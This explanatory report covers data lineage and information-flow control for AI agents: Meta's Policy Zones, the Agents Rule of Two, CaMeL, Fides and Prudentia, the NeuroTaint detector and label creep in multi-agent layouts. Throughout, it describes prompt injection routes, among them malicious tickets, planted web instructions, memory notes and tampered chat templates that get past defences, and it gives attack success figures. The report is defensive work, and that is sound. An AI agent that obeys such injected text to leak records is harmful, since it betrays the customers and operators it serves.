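Getting every team to report its own connections proved slow. Meta made faster progress by having shared code libraries record them. One of these libraries, PrivacyLib, attaches the same key to everything a job reads and writes, so that software can later link the job's inputs to its outputs. The key shows that a job read one table and wrote another, but not that data from the first ended up in the second.

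### The trouble with transformed values

Suppose a program replaces "Buddhist" with the code 7 before writing it to a log. A probe would find no match, although anyone with the list of codes could work out the person's religion. It would also find no match for the count of 2 in Meta's example, which reveals almost nothing about anyone's religion. Comparing values can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at what the program did to the data.

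Meta keeps both kinds of result. One set contains only the matches, and a larger set contains every pair of source and sink in the same request, for people to review. The larger set includes transformed values but also a lot of noise. A request with five sources and eight sinks produces 40 pairs, even if data moved between only two of them. (The matches can be wrong too. "Buddhist" is unlikely to appear in a log by chance, but a source value of 2 would match any unrelated 2.)

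Engineers therefore narrow the graph in rounds. Starting from the religion field, the software follows high-confidence connections and pauses at any asset it reaches through a low-confidence connection. An engineer or an automatic rule then determines whether that asset contains religious data. If it does, it becomes a starting point for the next round. If it doesn't, the software drops it, along with everything reachable only through it. The search ends when a round confirms no new assets.

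Rejecting one table early can spare engineers from checking hundreds of tables derived from it. But if an engineer wrongly rejects the log with the code 7 in it, the search also loses every table and model further along that path. Meta relies on its enforcement system to catch flows that the search misses. Meta says the tool reduced engineers' work by orders of magnitude, but it doesn't report how often they reject something they should have kept.

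### From a pair of glasses to a training job

In October 2025, Meta described how it extended the system to its AI glasses, which let wearers ask questions such as "What is that building?" The map has two branches:

- wearer's question → web server → model → answer
- web server → log → warehouse tables → training job → new model checkpoint

The first branch consists of run-time connections. Each time the web server calls a language model, the software records the input, the output and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) was used. The second branch consists of build-time connections, which link the warehouse tables to the training job and the checkpoints it produces.

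The map is useful for investigating a fault because it records the exact checkpoint on both branches. If a training table turned out to be poisoned, an engineer could trace it forward to the checkpoints trained on it and then to the answers those checkpoints gave. The support assistant's owner could do much the same with just the configuration of each fine-tuning run and a log of the model version and session behind each email.

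Meta's description of the glasses doesn't mention people who look at the recordings. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had reviewed footage from the glasses, including people undressing. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) covers a lawsuit that accuses Meta of hiding this review behind its privacy marketing. Meta disputes the allegations, and nobody has proved them in court. The company does say it may review data from people who use Meta AI, and that it takes steps to filter out identifying information.

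Meta's internal map may well include its contractors, but outsiders can't tell because the published version follows the data to a training job. A reviewer's screen is also a sink, or a place where data ends up. Data sent to another company is harder to follow because the shared libraries may not run there.

### Why the map wasn't enough

Meta originally enforced purpose limitation with what it calls point checks, which were conditions written into the code or lists of who could open each dataset. Engineers had to keep auditing these checks as the code changed (Meta, 2024). Adding lineage showed them which assets needed a check, but it detected forbidden transfers only after a delay, and people still had to audit many assets one by one.

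The company therefore built Policy Zones, which applies information-flow control. Labels stay with data as it moves, and the software blocks any flow that breaks a label's rules. For example, an engineer might write a query that copies religious views from Dating into a table for choosing advertisements. Before the query runs, a parser works out which tables it reads and writes. Another program compares the tables' labels with the stated purpose and would refuse this query. When that program approves a query, it issues a signed pass, which the warehouse checks before it opens the tables.

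Switching on such a system without preparation would break many legitimate jobs, so Meta introduces each rule in stages. Engineers label the source, then use the lineage map to find what lies downstream and where to place the zones. At first, Policy Zones only logs violations. Engineers deal with each one in one of three ways:

- If the use is allowed, they add the label to the output.
- If the use is forbidden, they block the flow.
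- If the output contains none of the protected data, they reclassify the flow, which lets it continue without the label.

After that, they turn on enforcement, and Policy Zones blocks any new flow that breaks the rule, even if it wasn't on the map.

Training jobs get a similar check. Meta (2025) uses the example of a spam filter trained on information about messages, such as delivery times. The training job takes on the label of the data it reads and passes it to any temporary tables and to the finished model. For the glasses, a job starts only if its purpose is permitted for all of its training datasets. If the purpose isn't permitted for one dataset out of twenty, an engineer has to fix the problem before the job can start. Other programs, called verifiers, monitor the connections over time and flag new or changed jobs.

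If the support assistant's owner had a rule against training on customer records, a check before training would stop the fine-tuning job, so none of those records would affect the weights.

### Labels that spread too far

A job that reads a protected table may hardly use it, but its output still gets the table's label by default. As later jobs pass the label on, it can spread to a lot of harmless data. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists this "label creep" among the main design challenges, along with managing reclassification.

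Reclassification stops the spread, but one wrong decision can remove protection from everything downstream. Meta therefore restricts how data with each label can be reclassified. A label might require an expert's review or a mathematical method that hides individuals' data. An earlier version of Policy Zones avoided most reclassification by using more complicated rules, but engineers found it too hard to work out why the system had blocked something.

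*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) describes three other early designs that needed rebuilding: passing policies automatically from service to service, using a single policy for every privacy requirement, and running all the checks at one chokepoint in front of the data stores. Each seemed sound and was quicker to build, but Meta later found gaps in all three.

Some gaps remained in 2025. Where Meta couldn't track what a non-SQL job did with its data, it went back to keeping the data physically separate. Policy Zones also has two versions, one for web and backend services and another for bulk processing. A process "eventually" copies requirements between them as data crosses over, but Meta doesn't say how long that takes.

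### How far to trust Meta's account

*Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026), a talk by two Meta employees at a USENIX conference, describes a graph that processes billions of edges across web, warehouse and AI systems. The graph stays in computer memory so that searches run quickly. Even a graph this large could miss an important connection or include many that don't exist in the real systems.

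Meta says it measures the lineage system's coverage, but its posts don't give the result or the share of recorded connections that are false. It also measures how many labels are right and how many it misses, but doesn't publish those figures. Nearly everything known about the system comes from Meta's own engineers, whose posts also promote the company's commitment to privacy. The posts are good evidence that automatic collection is possible across web servers, a warehouse and model training, but not of how well it works.

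Meta has published results for a different tool, which tracks data through WhatsApp by operating the app automatically. *Automated End to End Dynamic Taint Analysis for WhatsApp* (2024) reports that the tool found 89 flows that engineers later fixed, and caught half of the privacy-related flows serious enough to need escalation. That detection rate can't be applied to the lineage system, which uses several kinds of evidence, but it shows that a working data-flow tool can miss a large share of the serious cases and that Meta can measure that share.

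The system's focus on privacy also limits its use against attackers. Its labels describe what data is about and how Meta may use it. An engineer looking for indirect prompt injection would also need a label for text that a stranger could have written. In wiring B, a privacy map could show customer records going to the email tool, but it would not show that the ticket form lets an outsider request them.

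More fundamentally, probes, query logs and records of model calls cover only what has already happened. Before the GitHub demonstration, a record of past sessions might never have shown private code going to a public repository. Static analysis can find unused routes in ordinary programs, but it can't find every route open to an agent. A security map therefore also has to include what each session could do, as toxic flow analysis does. Meta's account suggests extending lineage to security but doesn't describe how.

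### Inventories from cloud providers

A company without Meta's resources may be able to get a simpler map from its cloud provider. Google Cloud's *Review AI security* describes a dashboard that finds a customer's models, data sources, agents and MCP servers, among other assets. Clicking on a model shows its endpoints (addresses where other software can call it) and its training dataset, and an additional service can check whether the dataset contains sensitive data. That covers the edge from the archive to the support assistant's weights, if the company trains the model on Google Cloud. Users can also see each asset's access permissions and change history, which would help them draw further connections by hand. The guide doesn't describe a view of which sources and tools an agent combines in one session, so the dashboard may not distinguish wiring A from wiring B. Like most product documentation,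 the guide gives no figures for how many assets or connections the software misses.

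## Using the map to block unsafe pathways

A company that finds an unsafe pathway on its map can remove one of the connections, reduce what it carries, or require a person to approve each use. It can also label the data and have software check every flow.

### Choosing which connection to cut

In wiring B, one session reads strangers' tickets, opens the customer archive and sends email. The table lists changes that would stop a stranger from getting another customer's records by email, and the drawbacks of each.

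| Change to wiring B | Cost |
|---|---|
| Remove form → session, and have customers choose from a menu | The assistant can't help with problems that aren't on the menu |
| Remove archive → session | Replies ignore the customer's history, so customers have to repeat it |
| Remove session → email tool, and send drafts to the staff screen | An employee has to send every reply |
| Narrow archive → session to the record of the customer who has logged in | People who can't log in get only a general reply |
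| Narrow session → email tool to the address in the one record the session opened | Customers who have lost access to that address don't get the reply |
| Require approval for every email | Replies take longer, and busy staff may approve them unread |

Narrowing access to the archive is probably the best of these. The assistant can still read the history it needs, but a model that follows instructions in a malicious ticket can't reveal other customers' records. The archive's own software has to enforce the limit, because an injection could override an instruction in the prompt template.

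If the company has also fine-tuned the model on the archive, restricting the archive leaves the path through the weights open. Removing the email tool blocks both paths. A reviewer should therefore list all the unsafe paths before choosing which connection to remove, and look for one that the paths share.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple rule for making this choice. It names three properties that an agent can have:

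- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but also covers agents that do damage without leaking anything, for example by deleting files.

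Wiring B has all three properties. Meta also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For example, the support assistant could read the ticket, permanently lose access to the email tool, and only then open the archive and write a draft for staff.

*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) calls the rule the best practical advice available. It cites a test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Models have become harder to trick since then, but removing a connection blocks the unsafe pathway even when the model is tricked.

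Willison also found a fault in the rule. Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C, but an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every system that matters, so an agent without B would have to work in a sandbox or away from live systems. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

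Whether wiring A passes depends on what property B covers. Its first session reads tickets and sends email but can't open the archive, so it appears to have only properties A and C. But a stranger might use the session to send phishing messages from a genuine company address. On Ayzenberg's reading, that arguably makes the email system sensitive, which would give the session all three properties.

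A commentary that shares the rule's title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. If it does, almost any agent with a memory has property C. Otherwise, an agent could save a malicious note in one session and act on it in another session where it never read the original text.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security measures. The rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, false information in a reply, or a user who clicks through a warning. It also can't distinguish theft from ordinary service, since an assistant that emails customers about their own orders can have all three properties.

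### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control allows or blocks each flow of data rather than the agent as a whole. Dorothy Denning set out the basic model in 1976. Every piece of data and every place it could go has a label. The labels are ordered, and ℓ ⊑ m means that data labeled ℓ may flow to a place labeled m.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂. The join is the lowest label that is at or above both. Denning required the labels to form a lattice, an order in which every pair has a join and a matching highest label below both. A result made from several inputs may go to a place labeled m only if

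ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊑ m

If every step follows this rule, the whole chain of direct flows does too, so the software only has to check one step at a time.

The support assistant needs labels with two parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted. Confidentiality is a list of people who may read the data, and when data is combined, only people on every list may read the result.

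Suppose a stranger's ticket asks for the record of a customer called Lee. The session's label changes as it reads:

| What the session reads | Label of that item | Label of the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| Stranger's ticket | Untrusted; stranger and staff | Untrusted; stranger and staff |
| Lee's record | Trusted; Lee and staff | Untrusted; staff only |

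If the model now tries to email the stranger, the software blocks the message because the stranger isn't on the list. It still allows a note on the staff screen. If Lee had sent the ticket, the final list would be "Lee and staff", and the reply could go out. The theft and the ordinary reply follow the same path on the map, but the software can distinguish them by their labels.

If the check compares the email's destination with the address in Lee's record, it works even when the stranger pretends to be Lee, because the reply would go to Lee.

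*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic rules for tools. A consequential action, such as paying a refund, is allowed only in a trusted session. A message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under the second rule alone, a stranger could still get the assistant to send them an email that falsely promises a refund, because the rule limits who may read a message, not what it says. Applying both rules to email would prevent that, but once the assistant had read a ticket, it could no longer answer any ticket automatically.

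If the company fine-tunes a model on the whole archive, the weights should get the join of every customer's label, which leaves only "staff" on the list. Every session would then start with that restriction and could not email any customers. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted and public, which is reasonable for a general model but wrong for one that has memorised customer records. The company would have to notice the archive → weights edge on its map and deal with it separately.

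### CaMeL and Fides

Once a basic agent with labels reads its first ticket, the whole session becomes untrusted and the agent can do very little. CaMeL and Fides avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work, an idea Willison proposed in 2023.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL, which it builds on, works. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second, "quarantined" model extracts facts from untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before every tool call.

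An injection can change a value, such as an address in an email, but it can't add a step to the program. The address also carries a tag showing that it came from an untrusted email, so a policy can block the program from sending private data there.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports much better security than three simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. The main restriction is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out requests such as "do whatever is on my to-do list".

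Fides, from Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text. It can also open the variable, but that makes the session untrusted.

A company could limit the quarantined model's answers to a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one choice from a list, and decide that these are safe enough to guide the plan. If the support assistant asks whether a ticket concerns delivery, a refund or a login, an injection can cause a wrong choice but can't supply a new instruction. The company should also limit the number of such answers, since small choices add up, as when a name leaked one letter at a time in the July 2026 attack on Claude.

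Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
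| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Fides's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's under the same checks, and 16 points higher with o1, a stronger reasoning model. But with GPT-4o, its rate was still 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. Some of this loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a label can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

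The result of zero successful attacks depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked all the fields used by the benchmark's attackers as untrusted, which a company can't do for attacks it hasn't seen. They also inspected the results by hand and reclassified some that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, including three against Fides with checks. The tests didn't use fixed-form answers, so they don't show how safe those are.

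Fides also does not block indirect flows of information. Suppose the agent sends a stranger a stock reply only when Lee has an unpaid bill. The reply contains no private data, but its arrival reveals the unpaid bill. Noninterference would forbid this, but Costa and colleagues consider that requirement too restrictive for practical agents.

### The cost in approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one above are unfair to information-flow control, because the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved everything in advance, while the protected agent gets no approvals. In practice, many agents ask the user before doing anything consequential. Labels can reduce these interruptions, because the agent needs to ask only when an action fails the policy check.

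They also built Prudentia, a version of Fides that tells the planning model what the labels and policies are, so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the agents completed these shares of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels | 35.5% |
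| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

When Kolluri and colleagues allowed unlimited approvals and used o4-mini, Fides completed 75.7% of the tasks. It needed a total of 36.8 approvals for the completed tasks, averaged over five runs of the benchmark. Prudentia completed slightly fewer, 73.2%, but needed only 19.2 approvals in total.

Users have fewer actions to approve partly because they can endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring it trustworthy. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email is malicious, that single endorsement approves everything that follows from it.

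Prudentia also blocked every attack in WASP, a test in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the agent's only real tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text, whereas a support assistant can't as easily avoid reading the tickets.

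Both studies assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested would get past these defences because their hidden instructions arrive in a part of the input that counts as trusted. Microsoft has built Fides into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, so developers no longer have to write the label tracking, but they still have to choose the labels and policies.

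### When influence leaves no copied words

Ordinary programs move data in ways that other software can trace. A language model reads everything together, and nobody can reliably tell from its output which parts of the input mattered. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways in which text can affect an action without an obvious trail:

- The model rewrites it. "Missed payments in March and April" becomes "has recently had trouble paying".
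- The text changes what the agent does. A web page says that all results must go to a certain address, and the agent sends the user's research there. The message contains nothing from the page itself.
- The agent saves the text and uses it in a later session, by which time the first session's labels have gone.

Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for all three in the log of a finished run. It compares meanings as well as words, and keeps labels attached to anything the agent saves. To detect a changed decision, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and uses a language model to assess whether the agent would still have made the same tool call.

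Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from an untrusted source was meant to reach or influence a sensitive tool. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. Ten of the 13 misses involved text whose meaning had weakened after rewriting or storage, and the other three involved changed decisions. Most false alarms came from outputs that covered the same topic as the source or repeated something the model already knew.

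These results came from GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, NeuroTaint flagged only about 55% of the positive scenarios. The stronger model may have refused to complete some of the attacks, and the scoring would still count those scenarios as misses because it is based on what was supposed to happen.

Fides did much worse as a detector, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms. The misses are hard to reconcile with its design. Once a session has read untrusted text, Fides should treat every later decision in that session as untrusted, including a changed choice of tool. The tested version also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests a problem with how it was set up. The false alarms are a fairer criticism, since a sensitive tool call that follows an untrusted source is often harmless.

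NeuroTaint works only after the run, so it can help a company investigate a leak but can't stop one. Its miss rate of 6.5% would also be too high for a barrier, because an attacker can keep trying. Users must add any sources and sinks that its default list lacks, which again requires a good map.

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that they rarely report records that would reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the whole chain from the original source to the final action.

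### Label creep

The safest policy is to assume that a model's output depends on everything it has read, but then labels keep getting more restrictive. Suppose the support assistant searches for "Lee" and opens the records of two customers with that name. Only staff may read both records, so the session can't email either customer, even if its reply uses just one record. Meta's engineers had the same problem with Policy Zones.

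*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a better arrangement of agents would help. It simulated groups of agents that share a task and pass results to one another, without running any language model. In the main tests, five agents split 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data. An agent that received or relayed sensitive data stayed marked as sensitive for the rest of the task.

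The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or took place in a marked agent. They compared each layout with an ideal one, in which agents that need each other's results have a direct link and no other links exist. With four sensitive calls, the extra share was as follows:

| Layout | How messages travel | Extra calls marked sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through a central coordinator | About 5 percentage points |
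| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | About 4 points |
| Ring | Around a circle of neighbours | About 3 points |
| Mesh | Directly between any two agents | None |

The difference comes from relaying, because a coordinator that has handled one sensitive result spreads the mark to every agent it later sends context to. The researchers compared nine layouts by density, the share of possible links that exist. The rank correlation between density and the share of marked calls was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser layout always had a smaller share of marked calls. Nine layouts are a small sample, though, and five of them were random networks.

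A company has to watch 10 links in a mesh of five agents and 190 in a mesh of 20. Using more agents reduced the share of marked calls, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. For example, a company could let only a billing agent open payment records.

Five percentage points is one call in 20, so the layout matters less than you might expect from the strong correlation. The simulation also doesn't show how many tasks would fail, because a marked call isn't necessarily blocked. A real coordinator might avoid part of the problem by passing on a sealed variable without opening it, as Fides does within a single agent.

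Adding agents creates a danger that the simulation leaves out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a system in which a database agent, a coordinator and an email agent all use CaMeL. The first two receive the attacker's text as tool output and treat it as untrusted. But the email agent receives the text as part of its assigned task, so its planning model reads the injected instruction and can send private data to the attacker. Companies that run such systems need to preserve labels at each handover, or splitting up the work could make an attack easier.

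### Who may lower a label

Even the ideal layout left many calls marked sensitive, so a useful system needs a way to lower labels. Endorsement does this for untrusted data, and declassification does it for private data by letting more people read it.

The model shouldn't decide on its own to endorse or declassify data, because an injection could cause it to do so. In Prudentia, the model may request an endorsement, but only the user can grant it. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation. They have the user approve the particular message instead.

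The support assistant's owner could divide the authority in a similar way. The person responsible for customer records could approve a standard message, containing only an order number and a delivery date, for the software to send to the customer who placed the order. An employee would have to approve any other message that failed the check, after seeing the recipient, the full text and the records it draws on. Permission to open the records shouldn't automatically include permission to release them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents, since a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

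People who see approval prompts too often become poor safeguards because they start approving without reading. An attacker may also influence what the prompt displays, for example by writing a ticket that makes a theft look like a routine request. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't change, but they leave the design of such a screen to future work.

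### Keeping the controls current

All these controls depend on an up-to-date map. Suppose the company restricts the email tool and six months later adds a tool that fetches delivery updates from a courier's website. The new tool can send data out inside the web addresses it requests. The email rule still works, but a stranger can now get the records out through the courier tool.

New tools should start with the most restrictive settings. Until someone has examined a tool, an agent's software should treat the tool's output as untrusted and assume that anything sent to the tool could reach an outsider. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three Rule of Two properties they involve, so that the software can allow each call, block it or ask for approval. A company would still need to check declarations from toolmakers it doesn't trust.

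Other changes are easier to miss because they don't add a tool. An administrator might let the email tool write to any address, or a developer might turn on memory between sessions. Retraining the model on customer records means the weights need a different label. Each of these changes should trigger a new search for unsafe paths before it goes live, and another round of test attacks on the paths that remain.

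Agents that can add new tools while they work are the hardest to keep mapped. Kim and colleagues rank agent designs by flexibility, from those with no tools to those that can use arbitrary ones, and note that each step gives attackers more opportunities. If the support assistant could install its own tools between releases, a review before the next release would come too late. The company would have to run the check at every installation or limit the assistant to a fixed list of tools.
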